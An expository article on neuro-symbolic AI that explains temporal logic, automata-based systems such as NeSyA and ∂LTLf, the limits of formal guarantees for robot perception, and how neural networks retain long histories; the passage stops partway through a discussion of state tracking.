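# Neuro-symbolic AI for reliable perception and action: learned recognition with formal guarantees

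## What is combined, and what would a guarantee say?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules, which people write and computers can check. In robots, vehicles and monitoring systems, a neural network called the perception network usually takes in a camera image or sensor signal and estimates which statements on a fixed list are true at that moment, such as "the road is blocked", "the driver is tired" or "a screw is in the gripper". Each statement is called a symbol. Explicit rules, many of them about order and time, then determine what follows. The perception network and the rules together make up a neuro-symbolic system.

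The main alternative is the end-to-end agent, which learns the whole path from sensor input to action, with no hand-written rules in between. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements, are a prominent current example. Advocates of neuro-symbolic systems mostly grant that end-to-end learning has greatly improved robots, but they claim that their own design allows proofs about behaviour that an end-to-end design cannot. How useful those proofs would be depends on the form of the rules and on exactly what the proofs would cover.

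### Symbols, traces and rules about time

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses a small driving example with three symbols: *tired*, *blocked* and *fast*. For one image, its perception network might output a probability of 0.8 that the driver is tired, 0.3 that the road is blocked and 0.6 that the car is going fast. Rules that work on such probabilities need extra machinery, so it is easier to start with symbols that are simply true or false. A trace is then the record of which symbols are true at each step. In a short trace, *tired* and *fast* might be true at the first step, only *blocked* at the second, none at the third and only *fast* at the fourth.

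Ordinary logic, with its *and*, *or* and *not*, can describe any single step of that trace but has no way to relate one step to another. Temporal logic adds operators that do. Four of them carry most of the load:

- X p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

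The version most common in neuro-symbolic learning is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which applies these operators to traces that end.

A standard example is G(req → F ack), which reads "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an acknowledgement." *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza, 2026), a survey of 91 publications selected from some 2,600, applies the formula to an industrial controller. An operator sends a request to stop a machine or open a valve, and a signal must later confirm that the controller has registered it. The formula allows one acknowledgement to answer ten requests, and it still holds if the acknowledgement comes a year late. Whoever writes the rule may well have meant something stricter, but a proof will cover only what is in the formula.

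In Manginas and colleagues' driving example, the rule is that whenever the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. In symbols, this is G((tired ∨ blocked) → X ¬fast), where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

### Checking a rule one step at a time

To check a rule like this, a computer turns it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step. The driving rule needs three states, which we can call *clear*, *alert* and *broken*.

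The automaton starts in *clear* and stays there as long as the driver is awake and the road is open, whatever the speed. If the driver is tired or the road is blocked at some step, it moves to *alert*. If the car is going fast at the next step, the automaton moves to *broken* and stays there permanently. If the car is slow but the driver is still tired or the road is still blocked, it stays in *alert*. If the car is slow, the driver is awake and the road is open, it returns to *clear*. A trace satisfies the rule when it ends in *clear* or *alert*. Ending in *alert* is acceptable because the trace has no further step in which the car could have broken the rule.

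On the trace above, the first step (tired and fast) moves the automaton from *clear* to *alert*. Going fast at that step is allowed, since the rule only restricts the step after. The second step (blocked, slow) keeps it in *alert*, the third returns it to *clear*, and the fast fourth step doesn't break the rule. If the second step had been "blocked and fast", the automaton would have gone to *broken* and stayed there, even if the driver went slowly from then on.

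Two properties of this automaton matter for everything built on it. First, for each combination of symbols, exactly one arrow leads out of each state, so there is always exactly one next state. Second, the automaton's current state is its only memory of the past, however long the trace is.

The arrows are labelled with formulas such as "not fast, and tired or blocked", which is why Manginas and colleagues call the machine a symbolic automaton. A classical automaton would need a separate arrow for each combination of true and false symbols, which here means 24 arrows instead of six. Each added symbol doubles the number of combinations. When the symbols have probabilities, each state has a probability too, and a program updates the state probabilities at every step with a matrix multiplication, as *Time to Reason* (2026) describes.

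### Safety and liveness

The driving rule fails at a definite step, when the automaton enters *broken*. Rules of this kind are safety rules. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* define them exactly as rules for which every violating trace starts with a finite "bad prefix" that no continuation can repair. *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks* (Borges, Garcez and Lamb, 2011) gives another example, in which a water pump must never be on while the water and methane levels are both high.

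The request rule's automaton, by contrast, has two states, "nothing outstanding" and "request outstanding", and no trap. However long an operator has waited, the acknowledgement may still come. This is a liveness rule, one that requires something to happen eventually. In the formal definition given in *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019), every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the rule, so watching a running system can never establish that it has broken a liveness rule.

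Tripakis also gives Alpern and Schneider's 1985 theorem that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "p until q" splits into the safety property "p does not lapse before q arrives" and the liveness property "q does arrive". The distinction matters in practice because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety rule, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. A parked car, for instance, never breaks the driving rule. A proof that a robot never violates its safety rules therefore doesn't show that it will get its work done.

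Both definitions concern infinite traces. In LTLf the trace is finite, and a request still outstanding at the last step is a violation, but only once the trace ends. Engineers often avoid this wait by setting a deadline. Another pump rule in Borges and colleagues' paper requires the pump to switch off within five steps of the engine getting too hot. If the pump is still running after the fifth step, the rule has been violated. The deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety rule, which is easier to monitor and enforce.

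### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee is a proved statement that a specification holds. To judge it, one needs to know the part of the system it covers, the property, the assumptions, the time span and, if the statement is not absolute, the probability. Suppose the developers of a controller that applies the driving rule to a real car prove that no "fast" command ever reaches the engine at the step after the perception network's output counts as *tired* or *blocked*. This guarantee covers the rule-checking software and the command line to the engine. The property is a safety rule, the statement is absolute, and it holds for as long as the system runs. It assumes that the car slows down within one step of the command.

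A passenger cares about the guarantee with "the driver is tired" in place of "the perception network's output counts as *tired*". The proof does not cover this version without the further assumption that the network is right about the driver. Much of the dispute over neuro-symbolic guarantees is about the difference between these two versions.

*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a proposal from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives a more industrial example, in which a robot has to drive a screw into an aluminium part. Before anything moves, a planner works out the steps (pick, align, insert, tighten, verify) and checks them against rules, including a torque limit of 0.6 newton metres. That limit comes from a table, by way of the part's design data, and is about as reliable as the table. The planner also checks that the screw and hole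 have matching threads. The hole's thread size comes from the design data, but the screw's comes from a vision-language model looking at a camera image, with a confidence of 0.70. If the model has misread the screw, the plan can still pass the check and be provably compliant even though the screw does not fit. The paper acknowledges this limitation by describing its plans as checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions", and its system keeps the confidence attached to each fact so that the planner can hold back the doubtful ones.

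People also tend to use the word "guarantee" for claims with quite different kinds of support. Manginas and colleagues' paper contains two of these kinds. One is a theorem that the probability their system assigns to each automaton state equals the total probability of all the traces that lead there. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of symbol probabilities, even nonsensical ones, because it concerns the calculation and not the images.

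The other is a test result. The researchers trained the system on synthetic images, in which noisy emojis stand for the symbols, and tested it on 200 new sequences for each of three rules. On the simplest rule, average accuracy was 1.0. On a rule with four states and four symbols, with sequences of 30 images, it was 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five runs. Unlike the theorem, these figures take perception into account. But they describe only the tested sequences, all from one generator, and even a perfect score on 200 sequences doesn't guarantee a correct result on the next one.

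A probabilistic bound lies between the two. Suppose a system classifies all 200 test sequences correctly. If its true error rate were 1.5 per cent or more, this would happen less than one time in twenty. We can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1.5 per cent, provided that future sequences come from the same source as the test set. The bound covers untested sequences too, but the assumption about their source may not hold on real roads.

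Bounds of this sort should state the time span they cover, because they weaken as that span grows. Suppose a perception network misreads a relevant symbol with a probability of at most one in a million per image. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 images in an hour, and adding up the individual probabilities gives at most a 3.6 per cent chance of a misreading in that hour. Over an eight-hour shift, the same sum gives a bound of almost 29 per cent.

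### The argument for hybrids

The case for neuro-symbolic systems rests on four premises. The survey by Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues contains material for all four, and Wickramarachchi and colleagues argue for three.

1. Agents that learn end to end come without guarantees that they will keep to a rule.
2. Such agents lose track of long histories.
3. Explicit rules are checkable.
4. Joining the rules to a neural network preserves what the rules prove.

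The claims about end-to-end agents give a reason to look for an alternative. Whether hybrid systems are that alternative depends on whether they can be checked and, above all, on how their learned and symbolic components are connected.

The two groups agree that guarantees are lacking. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues write that networks for sequential data have no built-in mechanism that ensures compliance with temporal constraints. Wickramarachchi and colleagues add that developers of vision-language-action systems have few ways even to express what a robot must not do, let alone audit it. It is hard to dispute that end-to-end agents usually come without a guarantee. The claim that they cannot have one is much stronger and easier to dispute, because researchers do have tools for proving properties of trained networks. The argument for hybrids relies on this stronger claim more than its proponents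 tend to acknowledge.

Only the survey relies on the premise about memory. It argues that attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks relate distant parts of their input, mainly captures local correlations within a bounded context, so constraints from far back get lost. The recent analyses it cites concern transformers in general and language models in particular, so concluding that a robot or a driving agent forgets in the same way is a further inference. Wickramarachchi and colleagues criticize brittleness in new surroundings, weak physical and causal reasoning, and inconsistent fine motor control, but they do not draw that conclusion about memory.

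The claim of checkability is the best supported. Checking one trace against an automaton takes a single transition per step. Establishing that *every* trace a system could produce satisfies a rule is harder, but model checking, a family of methods that search all reachable states of a formal model, does this routinely for hardware and software. However, even deciding whether a formula of linear temporal logic is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Some richer logics, about intervals of time, are undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. Model checking also needs a model of the system and its surroundings, and its results apply only to that model.

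The survey makes weaker claims about combining the learned and symbolic parts than its subtitle ("from architectures to verifiable and auditable systems") suggests. Any guarantee depends heavily on how the two are combined. In some systems the rules enter only during training, as a penalty on outputs that violate them. The network learns to violate them less often, but it can still do so in use. In others a filter checks each action before it takes effect and replaces forbidden ones. This gives a strict guarantee for the actions that get through, provided the filter has the right symbols to work with. Still others train the network without rules and extract rules from it afterwards, which helps people understand the network but doesn't constrain its behavior. The tightest combinations run learning and verification in a loop. The survey credits these with formal soundness, but notes in the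 same table that they need a lot of computation and have trouble with long time horizons.

Elsewhere, the survey says that explicit symbolic structure does not systematically guarantee coherent behaviour over a whole trace, because of approximations, uncertainty and reasoning shortcuts (cases where a system reaches the right answers from wrongly understood symbols). Often it defends the more modest claim that explicit rules let people see that a violation happened, and at which step. This auditability is valuable, but it is less than a guarantee. Wickramarachchi and colleagues locate their guarantees "at the planning level". Their paper presents a design and a worked example without experiments, so it shows how the components could be joined but not how well the combination works.

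### The first proofs, 2003 to 2011

Attempts to prove that a neural network can reproduce the consequences of logical rules go back more than twenty years. *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2003) gives an algorithm that translates temporal rules into neural networks. Each rule becomes a hidden neuron that acts as an *and* gate over the rule's conditions, and each output neuron acts as an *or* gate over the rules that share a conclusion. To represent time, the algorithm copies the network for each time point and connects each copy to the next. The paper states a theorem, with a sketched proof, that the resulting networks compute exactly the consequences of the rules. It applies the algorithm to the muddy children puzzle, in which children work out from one another's repeated silence whether their own faces are dirty.

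By 2011 Borges and colleagues had replaced the row of copies with a recurrent network, whose outputs feed back into its inputs after a delay, so that one network handles every time step. They proved, similarly, that for any program of temporal rules in their language, one can build a network that computes it. They then trained the network on examples of the pump's behaviour and extracted revised rules from it. They also used a model checker.

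The peer review of the 2026 survey included a small dispute over how much these systems guaranteed. The survey's first version left the systems out. An anonymous reviewer for the Neurosymbolic AI Journal called this a critical flaw and asked the authors to credit the early work with soundness proofs that most later systems lack. The authors did so in the revised version. An anonymous reviewer of that version, for the same journal, recommended acceptance but complained that the new claims about formal guarantees "verge on idealization", since the early systems relied on strong assumptions such as bounded time horizons and simple propositional rules.

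Both have a point, because the proofs exist and are narrow, arguably narrower than the second complaint suggests. The 2011 theorem covers the network that the translation algorithm builds. Training then changes the weights, and the theorem does not extend to the changed network, which is one reason Borges and colleagues had to extract rules again afterwards. The inputs to these networks were also already symbols. "Methane high" arrived as 1 or −1, with no camera or noisy sensor in between, so nobody had to ask whether the network had recognised the situation correctly.

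## How is a rule about time applied to uncertain perception?

The early systems received symbols that were already true or false, but a perception network outputs only probabilities, so an automaton whose next state depends on whether the driver is tired has no definite value to use. The simplest remedy is to round, counting a symbol as true when its probability is above one half. Suppose the outputs from the driving example, 0.8 for *tired*, 0.3 for *blocked* and 0.6 for *fast*, are followed by 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 for the next image. After rounding, the driver is tired both times and the car is fast only the first time, so the driving rule holds. This ignores the 30 per cent chance that the car was still going fast at the second step. Rounding also hinders learning. If the network's 0.8 became 0.79, the rounded value would stay the same, so it would give a training procedure no information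 about which way to adjust the network.

NeSyA, the system of Manginas and colleagues, keeps the probabilities and runs the automaton on all possible traces at once.

### One image: the weighted model count

Take a single arrow of the automaton, the one that keeps it in *alert*. Its formula is ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked), where ∧ means "and". Three symbols allow eight combinations of true and false, and three of these satisfy the formula. On the first image their probabilities are:

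- tired only: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- blocked only: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- tired and blocked: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

The total, 0.344, is the weighted model count of the formula: the summed probability of all truth assignments that satisfy it. (Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model".)

Listing every assignment soon becomes impractical, since 30 symbols already have about a billion, and no known method is efficient for every formula. NeSyA therefore compiles each formula into a circuit before training starts. For this arrow, a suitable circuit expresses "not fast, and either tired, or not tired but blocked". This is equivalent to the original formula, but the two branches of the "or" can no longer both be true, so NeSyA can add their probabilities. The parts joined by "and" share no symbols, so it can multiply theirs. The result is 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344, as before.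 With the original wording, adding 0.8 and 0.3 would have given an impossible probability of 1.1.

Circuits with these two properties are called d-DNNF. A computer can evaluate one in a single pass, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Compilation doesn't remove the difficulty, because some formulas have only enormous circuits. But the system compiles a formula only once, and then reuses the circuit for every image.

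### Two images: multiplying the state probabilities forward

NeSyA does this for every arrow and puts the results in a transition matrix. For the first image, the matrix is:

| From | to *clear* | to *alert* | to *broken* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| *alert* | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 |
| *broken* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, because exactly one arrow out of each state applies. The automaton starts in *clear*, so its initial state probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying them by the matrix gives 0.14 for *clear*, 0.86 for *alert* and 0 for *broken*.

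In the second image's matrix, the row for *clear* is 0.03, 0.97, 0 and the row for *alert* is 0.021, 0.679, 0.3. Multiplying again gives:

- *clear*: 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 ≈ 0.022
- *alert*: 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 ≈ 0.720
- *broken*: 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258

The rule holds if the automaton ends in *clear* or *alert*, which has probability 0.742. (Manginas and colleagues' paper has 0.7179 where it should have 0.7197 in the final sum, but its total is right.)

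With only two images, we can check the answer directly. The sequence breaks the rule only if the driver was tired or the road was blocked in the first image (probability 0.86) and the car was fast in the second (probability 0.3). Longer sequences need the matrices, because thirty images with three symbols each have about 10²⁷ possible traces. NeSyA computes the total over all of them with thirty small matrix multiplications.

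### Learning from one label per sequence

The 0.742 is computed from the network's outputs using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is therefore differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how much it would change if any output changed slightly. Raising *fast* on the second image by 0.01 lowers the probability that the rule holds by 0.0086. Raising *tired* on the first image by the same amount lowers it by 0.0021, and raising *blocked* there lowers it by 0.0006. The other three outputs have no effect because the rule doesn't depend on them in a sequence this short.

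Suppose this sequence is labelled "rule broken". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct label, here −ln 0.258, or about 1.35. (With the label "rule kept", it would have been only 0.30.) Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing the network's weights so that, on images like these, the probability of *fast* rises most in the second image and the probability of *tired* rises a little in the first.

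The network can be trained with a single yes-or-no label per sequence, for whether the sequence keeps the rule, and no labels for individual images. Such labels usually take much less work to produce than labels for every symbol in every image. In the driving experiments, Manginas and colleagues trained on 200 labelled sequences per rule, half of which kept the rule and half of which broke it. One label isn't enough to identify which symbol the network got wrong, but as sequences are added, fewer readings of the images fit all the labels. Sometimes a wrong reading also fits them all, and the network may then learn that reading, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

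### The independence assumption

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 by 0.4 is correct only if the symbols are independent given the image. Once we have the image, finding out that the road is blocked must not change the probability that the driver is tired. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as NeSyA does, requires a similar assumption about time.

The assumption about time can fail badly. If a driver wears sunglasses, the network might output a 0.5 probability of *tired* for each of ten images taken within a second. The calculation then puts the probability that the driver was never tired at 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But the driver and the glasses are the same in every image, and tiredness doesn't change that quickly, so the right answer is close to 0.5. Manginas and colleagues' theorem still holds, but for a probability distribution that doesn't fit the driver.

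Most systems of this kind accept the independence assumption because it lets a network use one output per symbol, whereas a fully general network would need one for each combination of symbols. Researchers disagree about how much harm the assumption does. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never both on. If training rewards a network only for satisfying that constraint, a network that treats the lamps as independent reaches the lowest loss by becoming certain that one particular lamp is off, even if nothing in the image shows which. It cannot represent that one lamp is on and that either is equally likely. They prove that, in general, an independent network can satisfy a constraint with certainty only by fixing some symbols at true or false so that the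 constraint holds whatever the other symbols are.

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied that the bias came from training only on examples that satisfy the constraint. They used handwritten ones and zeros to represent lit and unlit lamps, and included examples that violated the constraint. Their independent networks then learned to read both lamps almost perfectly. When they removed the violating examples, the bias came back. NeSyA's loss uses both kinds of example, so the original criticism doesn't apply to it directly.

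Three months later, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) answered this reply with a different task. In the traffic-light task, a violation can only mean that both lamps are on, which reveals what a "one" looks like. In the new task, the label records only whether two digits differ, so it doesn't reveal which digit is which. All 20 training runs predicted the labels correctly, but 11 had learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. With such data, the sensible response to two different digits is to split the probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). An independent network can't do this. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, it spreads the probability over all four pairs, and its predictions of the label are no better than chance.

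A network with a separate output for each pair learned the even split when given a suitable loss function. But on the traffic-light task, the same design read only 76 per cent of the symbols correctly, against 99.9 per cent for an independent network. Assuming independence therefore seems to do little harm where the labels are enough to determine the symbols, and it can even help. It does harm where the labels are not enough or where part of the scene is hidden, as in van Krieken and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose view is partly blocked. A system meant for real roads will often face such conditions.

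### Speed, and a test on real video

Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA's speed with that of DeepStochLog and DeepProbLog, two more general systems that combine neural networks with probabilistic logic. All three compute the same probabilities, so they reach the same accuracy. On the most complex driving rule, with 30 images per sequence, one training update on 16 sequences took NeSyA 0.08 seconds and DeepStochLog about 30 seconds. On the simplest rule, one sequence of 15 images took NeSyA 0.02 seconds and DeepProbLog 140 seconds. NeSyA is much faster because its automaton carries only a few state probabilities from one step to the next.

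Another test used real video from a dataset called CAVIAR, with eight sequences for training and three for testing. The sequences averaged 411 frames. For each frame, the system received cropped images of two people and a true-or-false value for whether they were close together, and had to classify the pair as meeting, moving or neither. NeSyA's perception network estimated whether each person was walking, running, active or inactive, and a three-state automaton used these estimates to identify the event. For comparison, two purely neural systems, one using an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and the other a transformer, had to identify the event from the images without rules.

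Each system's score is its macro F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. At its best learning rate, NeSyA averaged 0.85 (standard deviation 0.20) on the test videos over ten runs, the transformer 0.78 (0.14) and the LSTM 0.56 (0.21). NeSyA scored highest at all three learning rates, with about a tenth of the transformer's parameters.

Still, the 0.07 lead over the transformer is only about one standard error. The ten runs also used the same three test videos and differed only in their random starting points, so they don't show how the result would vary with other footage. NeSyA had a large advantage, too. The researchers generated the event labels by running its own automaton on the annotated activities, because the human event labels sometimes disagreed with the rules about when an event began or ended. The neural competitors had to learn from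 examples the exact rule that NeSyA already contained. Manginas and colleagues advise caution because the dataset is small. The test suggests that correct rules help when data are scarce, but it didn't measure what happens when the rules are slightly wrong.

### Degrees of truth instead of probabilities

An older approach treats the network's outputs as degrees of truth and combines them with fuzzy logic. *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, 2023) translated an LTLf formula into an automaton, interpreted the automaton in fuzzy logic and trained the perception network from sequence labels alone. The system, now usually called FuzzyA, classified sequences better than recurrent networks did.

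*Time to Reason*, published in August 2026, drops the automaton as well. Its system, ∂LTLf, evaluates the formula directly, from its symbols up to its outermost operator. "Always p" becomes a long "and" over the remaining steps, and "eventually p" a long "or". The result depends on how "and" and "or" are calculated, and the paper compares three ways. In all three, "not a" is 1 − a. The last column shows the result of each for the driving rule and two images from earlier.

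| Reading | a and b | a or b | Driving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b | 0.7 |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 0.742 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 | 0.7 |

The Product reading gives the same answer as NeSyA here because each network output enters the calculation only once. It gives a different answer when an output enters more than once. For example, suppose the rule is that every request is eventually acknowledged. In a two-step trace, a request occurs at each step with probability 0.5, and an acknowledgement can occur only at the second step, also with probability 0.5. The rule holds with probability 0.625, but the Product reading gives 0.5625 because it treats the single acknowledgement as two independent events, one for each request. A fuzzy score is therefore not a probability in general and can't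 be used as one in a probabilistic guarantee.

Fuzzy readings can also break equivalences that hold in ordinary temporal logic. Some still hold under all three readings. For instance, "always p" has the same value as "not eventually not p", and "eventually p" has the same value as "true until p". Others hold only under Gödel. One of these involves "p weak until q", which means that p holds until q does, or for ever if q never holds. In ordinary logic this is the same as "p until q, or always p". *Time to Reason* gives a two-step trace in which p has the values 0.5 and 0.4 and q the values 0.6 and 0.7. Under the Product reading, "p weak until q" has the value 0.764 and "p until q, or always p" has the value 0.792. Under Łukasiewicz the values are 1 and 0.8. The proof of this equivalence uses the distributive law, by which "a and (b or c)" equals "(a and b) or (a and c)", and that law holds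 only under the Gödel reading.

Under a fuzzy reading, two engineers could write the same rule in two forms that are equivalent in ordinary LTLf, yet train their networks towards different targets. NeSyA avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of the traces that satisfy a rule, and equivalent formulas have the same satisfying traces. All three fuzzy readings also agree with ordinary LTLf when every symbol is exactly 0 or 1.

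In training, the Gödel reading does worst of the three, though one might expect it to do best. *Time to Reason* tests them on sequences of handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, with one label per sequence, and measures the percentage of individual images the network learns to recognise. With two classes of image, Gödel and Product both reach 99.9 per cent. With eight classes and a longer rule, Product reaches 89.2 per cent, Łukasiewicz 37.6 and Gödel 19.9.

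The driving example helps explain the gap. Gödel takes the larger or smaller of two values and discards the other, so the score of 0.7 comes entirely from *fast* on the second image. A training label would correct that one output and leave *tired* and *blocked* on the first image unchanged. Under Łukasiewicz, *tired* and *blocked* add up to more than 1, so the result is capped at 1 and small changes in either value have no effect. A long "and" under Łukasiewicz passes no learning signal unless the average degree of truth is very high, above 0.9 for ten steps. The Product reading passes some signal to nearly every step.

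### How the fuzzy and probabilistic systems compare

In Manginas and colleagues' driving experiments, NeSyA was more accurate than FuzzyA and trained faster. With 30 images per sequence, FuzzyA reached 98 per cent accuracy on the simplest of the three rules, but only 55 and 50 per cent on the others, where guessing would get 50. NeSyA scored 100, 94 and 97 per cent. Training took two to four minutes for NeSyA and between half an hour and an hour and a half for FuzzyA. Manginas and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to the use of probabilities.

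Later evidence points to a different cause. *Time to Reason* tests both the original FuzzyA and a modified version that rescales the state values at each step and replaces the original loss function with the standard one that NeSyA uses. On one digit task with four classes, the original recognised 44.5 per cent of images and the modified version 97.4 per cent, the same as NeSyA. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the new loss function. The tasks differ from the driving benchmark, so the same change might not have closed the gap there, but the results make it doubtful that fuzzy logic itself caused the gap.

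With the Product reading, ∂LTLf is about as accurate as NeSyA and much faster. On most tasks with short sequences, the two recognise images about equally well. The gaps are largest for the most complex rules of one family, where ∂LTLf recognised 92.7 per cent of digits and NeSyA 88.4 per cent. On sequences of 200 steps with eight classes, ∂LTLf classified 94.7 per cent correctly and NeSyA 92.9 per cent. At that length, the rule calculations for one pass through the training data took 1.6 seconds in ∂LTLf and 32.6 in NeSyA. With a simpler rule, they took 0.008 seconds in ∂LTLf and 5.9 in NeSyA.

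These times don't include building the automaton, whose size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case. NeSyA also has to process a sequence in order, while ∂LTLf can evaluate "always" and "eventually" over many steps in parallel. The comparison is limited because the ∂LTLf team timed its own reimplementation of NeSyA, used only synthetic sequences, and tested rules that were fairly simple combinations of standard patterns.

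The same tests included two neural networks without any rule. On the 200-step sequences with eight classes, they classified 53 and 56 per cent correctly, barely better than guessing. They had to learn both what the images showed and what the rule was from 800 training sequences, so the result is evidence that a known rule is very useful when labels are few. It is little evidence of what such networks could do with much more data.

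The choice of method for training a perception network therefore depends largely on speed, and the fuzzy method is faster. A statement such as "the rule holds with probability 0.742" requires the exact calculation, and its accuracy still depends on the network's probabilities and the independence assumption.

### Training with a rule and enforcing it

Many rules for robots concern continuous quantities such as speed or distance, and signal temporal logic (STL) handles these without first turning them into symbols. It scores how far a signal is from violating a rule. If the limit is 50 and the measured speeds are 42, 47 and 45, then "always below 50" holds with a margin of 3, the smallest margin at any moment. "Eventually below 50" uses the largest margin instead, and a negative result means a violation. (The STL literature calls this margin "robustness", which is different from a network's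 robustness to small changes in its input.) In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) smooth the margin slightly to make it differentiable, and use a proof assistant to show that its sign is correct as the smoothing shrinks to zero. They tested this by planning a path for a medical robot that had to spend five seconds at a medicine cabinet, then five at a patient's bedside, and return to its dock, all within 50 seconds and without speeding or hitting the furniture. The first path cut through obstacles, but after 500 rounds of adjustment it satisfied the whole rule.

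Training a system with a rule does not guarantee that the system will obey it. Training lowers the average loss on the training examples. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, an average of 0.01 means that this probability is typically about 99 per cent on those examples. A few of them could still violate the rule badly, and the average guarantees nothing about images the network has never seen. The robot's path is a single finished object, so anyone can check it against the rule before the robot moves. A network that produces a new path for every new room would need a check each time, or a proof that covers all rooms. *GradSTL* proves that its loss function is correct, but not that a network trained with it will obey the rule.

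NeSyA and ∂LTLf keep the rule in the system after training, but use it to evaluate behavior. Some properties then hold whatever the network outputs. In the driving automaton, for example, the probability of *broken* can never go down because no arrow leads out of that state, but the calculation doesn't make the car slow down.

To enforce a rule, a system has to act on its own outputs while it is running. Chevallier and colleagues describe an earlier method by Liu and colleagues that does this with a component called BarrierNet, which modifies a network's output to guarantee that it satisfies an STL rule. However, the method can't handle rules with "until", and its safety conditions are limited to reaching or avoiding circular regions.

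## Does an automaton or a trained network remember better over long periods?

A component that enforces a rule has to remember what happened earlier. If an operator asked for a valve to close forty minutes ago and no acknowledgement has come, the system must still remember the request. An automaton stores it as its current state, unchanged for as long as it runs, while a trained network stores it in numbers that it has learned to update. The survey by Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues treats the loss of such distant facts as a main weakness of end-to-end agents. For rules that temporal logic can express, theory only partly supports this criticism. In experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), automata with the correct rules did worse than a trained network, apparently because their perception network kept giving them wrong readings.

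### How trained networks lose the past

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it with each new input. Training has to trace an error in the final answer back to the step that caused it, and each step back multiplies the learning signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.2 per cent of the signal is left after 60 steps, so the network learns little about how the first step affected the answer. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 300-fold over the same 60 steps and training becomes unstable. LSTMs reduce the problem with gates that can carry a value forward almost unchanged. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, note that newer architectures such as Mamba may have the same problem, since their updates also involve long products.

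A transformer keeps a record of every step in its context and, at each new step, takes an average of the record weighted towards whatever looks relevant. Steps don't lose weight merely because they are old. But *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record grows with every step and the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. When the context is full, part of the record has to be dropped. Recall also gets less precise as the record grows. Suppose the network gives the operator's request 148 times the weight of any irrelevant step. The request then receives 72 per cent of the total weight among 60 steps, 29 per cent among 360, and only 1.5 per cent among 10,000. A network can learn a sharper preference, but training on short sequences does little to encourage one.

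State-space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size, so they do not need a record that grows with the input. In Mamba-2, the new state is the old state times a factor α, plus a contribution from the current input. The network computes α from the current input. Its value always lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the old state that the layer keeps.

A network that keeps almost all of its state at each step can still forget over long periods. Suppose one number in the state jumps to 1 when a request arrives, is multiplied by α at every later step, and marks the request as outstanding while it is above 0.5. If α is 0.99, the number is still 0.55 after 60 steps, so a network trained on sequences of 60 steps makes no mistakes, and nothing in training would push α closer to 1. On a longer sequence, the number falls below 0.5 after 69 steps and the network loses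 the request.

In some linear state-space models, an input's effect fades more slowly at first. Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, proves that the effect after k steps scales as k^(m−1) × ρ^k, where ρ is the dominant factor and m describes how far parts of the state feed into one another. With ρ at 0.99 and m at 2, the effect grows for about 100 steps before fading. Within a single Mamba layer, the parts of the state don't feed into one another, so m is 1 and the effect fades from the start.

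### Which histories can a network follow at all?

Besides how much a network's memory fades, theorists study which kinds of history an architecture can track at any length, even with ideal weights. In this problem, which they call state tracking, a sequence of updates changes the state of a small world, and the network must output the final state.

A light switch that flips with each press is a simple case, because the network only has to track whether the number of presses is odd or even (the parity). Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is harder, because the order of the swaps matters. If a ball starts under the cup in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3 and then those in positions 3 and 5 moves it to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3.

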